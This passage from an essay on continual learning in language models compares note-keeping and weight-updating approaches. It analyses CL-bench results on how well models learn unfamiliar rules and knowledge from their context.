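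A more practical reply is that models may not need new weights if they write good enough notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (also known as *When Memories Get Good*) proposes training models to do this. After a task, the model would write notes, and a fresh copy would use them on the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. The reward would be based on the combined results, minus a penalty for length. Including unrelated tasks should teach the model when to ignore a note. The post calculates that a million-token window could hold 50 days of notes, at 10,000 tokens a day, and still have half its space free for work. A new model would then inherit the notes and compress them.

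The post describes the proposal as a sketch, and its author had not yet run an experiment on it. Such notes would work well for the project file, because the changes to login fit in two sentences. They are a weaker answer to Byrnes if an expert can't put her understanding into notes that a newcomer could use, as his example about the teenager is meant to show.

Others expect progress to come from updating weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a design called Hope, in which some layers update quickly as the model reads and others update slowly. In one experiment, models had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in the context. With ordinary learning from context, models forgot the first language when they learned the second. With layers that updated at three different speeds, scores were nearly as high as for learning one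 language alone.

This is better evidence about unfamiliar material than finding a hidden four-digit number. It is still much less demanding than learning a new science, because the model already knew other languages and what translation involves. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the work behind Hope probably just makes models forget a little less. He thinks a system that learns as well as a human would also have to collect its own training data and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

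### Testing new rules and knowledge

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University, comes closer to Byrnes's textbook. Experts wrote 500 contexts full of material that models were unlikely to know. Some contexts describe an invented legal system for a fictional country or a new programming language, while others alter real scientific definitions or draw on obscure specialist documents. Each context comes with several tasks, 1,899 in all, and about half depend on the answers to earlier ones. When Dou and colleagues withheld the contexts, the model they tested solved fewer than 1 percent of the tasks.

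When given the contexts, ten leading models of 2025 solved an average of 17.2 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best at 23.7 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1 percent and GPT-5.2 at 18.1 percent.

The scoring may make these results look worse than they are. A task has 16.6 requirements on average, and a model must meet all of them to solve it. If a model met each requirement 92 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would solve about 24 percent of tasks with 17 requirements. Some requirements concern format, and about a third or more of each model's failures included a format error. Still, more than half the failures involved ignoring something in the context, and at least 60 percent involved misusing the context.

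Scores varied widely with the kind of material. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40 percent of tasks that required applying explicit legal or regulatory provisions, while most models solved fewer than 15 percent of those about new mathematical systems. The average was 11.8 percent on tasks that required finding patterns in data or working inside a simulated environment. Models were therefore better at applying a written rule than at working one out, which fits Byrnes's distinction between information and knowledge. But working out a rule is also hard in familiar subjects, so to isolate the effect of novelty, researchers would need to pair each task with an equally complex one about something the models already know.

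More reasoning helped only a little. GPT-5.1 rose from 21.2 to 23.7 percent between low and high effort, and GPT-5.2 gained nothing or got worse in several categories. DeepSeek's models gained far more from reasoning on MRCR and CorpusQA, but the baseline there was no reasoning rather than low effort. Scores also fell as inputs got longer. Claude Opus 4.5 lost more than 20 points between the shortest and longest inputs, though longer inputs probably also contain more rules to learn.

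Later work suggests that engineering will not easily solve this problem. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve existing methods on CL-bench and found limited gains over giving the model the full context. *CLBench-V* (2026), a related test with charts, maps and other images, distinguishes between finding evidence, applying new information and learning new knowledge, and treats the last as the hardest.

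These first scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may do much better. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a newer model can work out unfamiliar rules, at least in small games. Even the 2025 models learned something from their contexts, since they could solve almost nothing without them. This suggests that a model with fixed weights can learn some unfamiliar material, although an invented legal system resembles real ones in ways that Byrnes's new science would not.

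CL-bench can't test Byrnes's claim about familiarity that builds up over months. Its average context has 10,400 tokens, which a person could read in about half an hour, and the longest would take a little over three hours. Byrnes expects models to compare well with people over such short periods. A closer test would have an engineer, a model that keeps notes and a model that updates its weights join the same unfamiliar project on the same day, then compare their work after a day, a week and three months. If the engineer pulled steadily ahead of the model with notes but not the one that updated its weights, Byrnes would be right that notes can't replace weight updates.
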